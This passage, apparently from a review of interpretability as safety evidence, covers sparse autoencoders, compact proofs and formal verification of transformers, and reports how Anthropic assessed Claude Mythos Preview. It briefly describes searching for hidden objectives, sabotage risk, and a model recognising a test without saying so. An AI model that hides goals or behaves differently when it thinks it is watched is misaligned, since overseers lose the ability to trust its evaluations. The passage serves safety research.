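The proposal also covers only part of the problem it is meant to address, because it is limited to claims of the form "the model reliably does this in that context", which the verifier can check on new examples. A claim that the model refuses dangerous requests fits this form, but a claim that it has no hidden objectives does not, because no set of examples can settle it.

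Barez and colleagues view the evidence similarly but are more cautious in their conclusion. They recommend interpretability as one of several layers of defense, alongside behavioral tests, attempts to break the model, and formal verification where possible. One reason they give is that even careful explanations get replaced. One research team explained how small networks learn group operations, a kind of abstract arithmetic. A second team argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third then showed that both were incomplete.

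Using a score to approve models also gives developers a reason to raise the score itself. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a review of 373 studies of AI evaluation and safety, recommends validating measures of a model's internals before treating them as safety metrics. A score can improve without any change in the model. For example, copied units lower MIG, so a developer could raise it just by deleting duplicate units from an autoencoder.

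### What developers report

Anthropic has published several detailed assessments of its Claude models. The part of its *Risk Report* (2026) on sabotage starts from prior expectations, including experience with earlier models and what training rewards, then turns to an alignment assessment made before release. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview also draws on how people use the model, monitoring of its training, and its capacity for hidden reasoning and keeping secrets.

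The company also examines the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of its methods for Mythos Preview, researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. They then used gradients to find the units that affected what the model did, such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

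Anthropic also searched the model's activations for signs that it recognized a test without saying so. Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* that the researchers then suppressed those signs and checked whether the model behaved differently.

None of this evidence is a completeness, informativeness or MIG score. The researchers chose units by their estimated effect on the model and tested at least one finding by intervention, which avoids the main weakness of scores based on recorded values. Their results can show that a concept was active when the model did something, or that suppressing it changed the behavior, but not that the autoencoder found every dangerous concept.

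Events outside the laboratory can also change the overall judgment of a model's safety. Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misalignment for Claude Fable 5.1 from "very low" to "low", and attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents. An information score calculated on ordinary inputs would probably not have changed.

If Google DeepMind based a safety claim on an information score, that would be hard to reconcile with the company's 2025 view that methods based on correlation give little confidence. Other developers may use different evidence.

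### What a proof costs

Compact proofs show what is needed to turn an explanation into a certificate. Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, so running a model on all of them is barely feasible. Doing so proves the model's exact accuracy without explaining how the model works.

An explanation makes a shorter proof possible. These models' attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 for each step up in its value, and they copy the number they attend to most. The parts of this calculation combine in a way that lets the proof skip most inputs. For example, to show that a model handles 5, 20, 63, 12 correctly, the proof only needs to check simpler inputs that contain 63, end in 12 and include at most one of the other two numbers.

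If the explanation leaves out a part of the model that could push the answer in the wrong direction, the proof must assume that it does. An output completeness score, by contrast, measures what happens on average. The table shows how much certainty different proofs lost in exchange for requiring less work, averaged over 151 models.

| Method of proof | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
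| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Separate the model into its main paths and check simpler inputs | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how attention depends on size | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a technique for combining errors more tightly | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second method needs about a four-millionth of the work and still gives a strong result. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that one can grade any explanation by how tight a bound it gives and how short the proof is. Grading this way solves the problem of explanations that merely copy the model. A copy of the weights leads to the longest proof, because the only way to use it is to run the model on every input.

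Compact proofs have also helped researchers compare rival explanations. For the networks that learn group operations, the third team's more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound with a proof of the same length.

Even a valid proof certifies only what its theorem states. A proved accuracy of 95.3% allows errors on about 790,000 of the 16.8 million inputs, and the proof doesn't rule out that these are the most harmful errors. Gross and colleagues' method works with any precisely defined measure of performance, so in principle a proof could state that the model never gives a certain output. For a language model, someone would first have to define "harmful" precisely enough for a proof.

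The larger obstacle is scale. These models have one layer and about 8,300 parameters, and they lack some standard parts of a language model. When Gross and colleagues simplified several of the model's matrices at once, their proof had to allow for all the small errors adding up. The resulting limit was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't add up in practice.

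*Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) tries to avoid the need for a new handwritten proof for each model. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one list of units. The proof tracks the error through the layers, multiplying the existing error at each layer by the most that layer could amplify it, then adding any new error. If every layer could double the error, ten layers could multiply it by about 1,000.

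Much of the new error arises because several units affect the same neuron at once. In ordinary crosscoders for a language model with 33 million parameters, the strongest unit accounted for only 30% of the total effect on a typical neuron. Changing how the crosscoders were trained raised this to 60%, and they reconstructed the activations almost as accurately as before. The bounds are informative for individual layers of one type, but they still guarantee nothing about the whole model.

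*Compact Proofs* covers every input in a defined set. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead takes a finding about one input and certifies that it holds for all sufficiently similar inputs. Similar inputs differ only by small changes to continuous values, so the certificate doesn't cover replacing one word with another. The paper certifies up to four layers of an artificial transformer, and it shows that certificates can guide the removal of components in a model with 1,218 parameters.

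Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, reached the scale of GPT-2 by changing the model, removing a standard operation that makes proofs difficult and replacing some attention heads with short, readable programs. The final circuit, which chooses between a single and a double closing quotation mark, has three connections. In 67 seconds, a solver (software that checks logical and arithmetic statements) verified that the circuit was right on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list and that small changes to its final activations couldn't alter its answers.

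The proof is most useful for covering the infinitely many small changes to activations, since anyone could check the 1,280 answers by running the model. It doesn't cover other prompts, and the solver found one that the circuit gets wrong. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit needed all 144 attention heads.

An earlier attempt with a much smaller model shows why checking the answers isn't enough. Somani replaced an attention head with a readable program and retrained the model until it performed well again. But the model had learned to give the right answers without using the program. Somani prevented this in the larger model by training only the parts that stop contributing when the program is switched off. The resulting proof applies to the rebuilt model, so a company could rely on it only if it deployed that model instead of the original.
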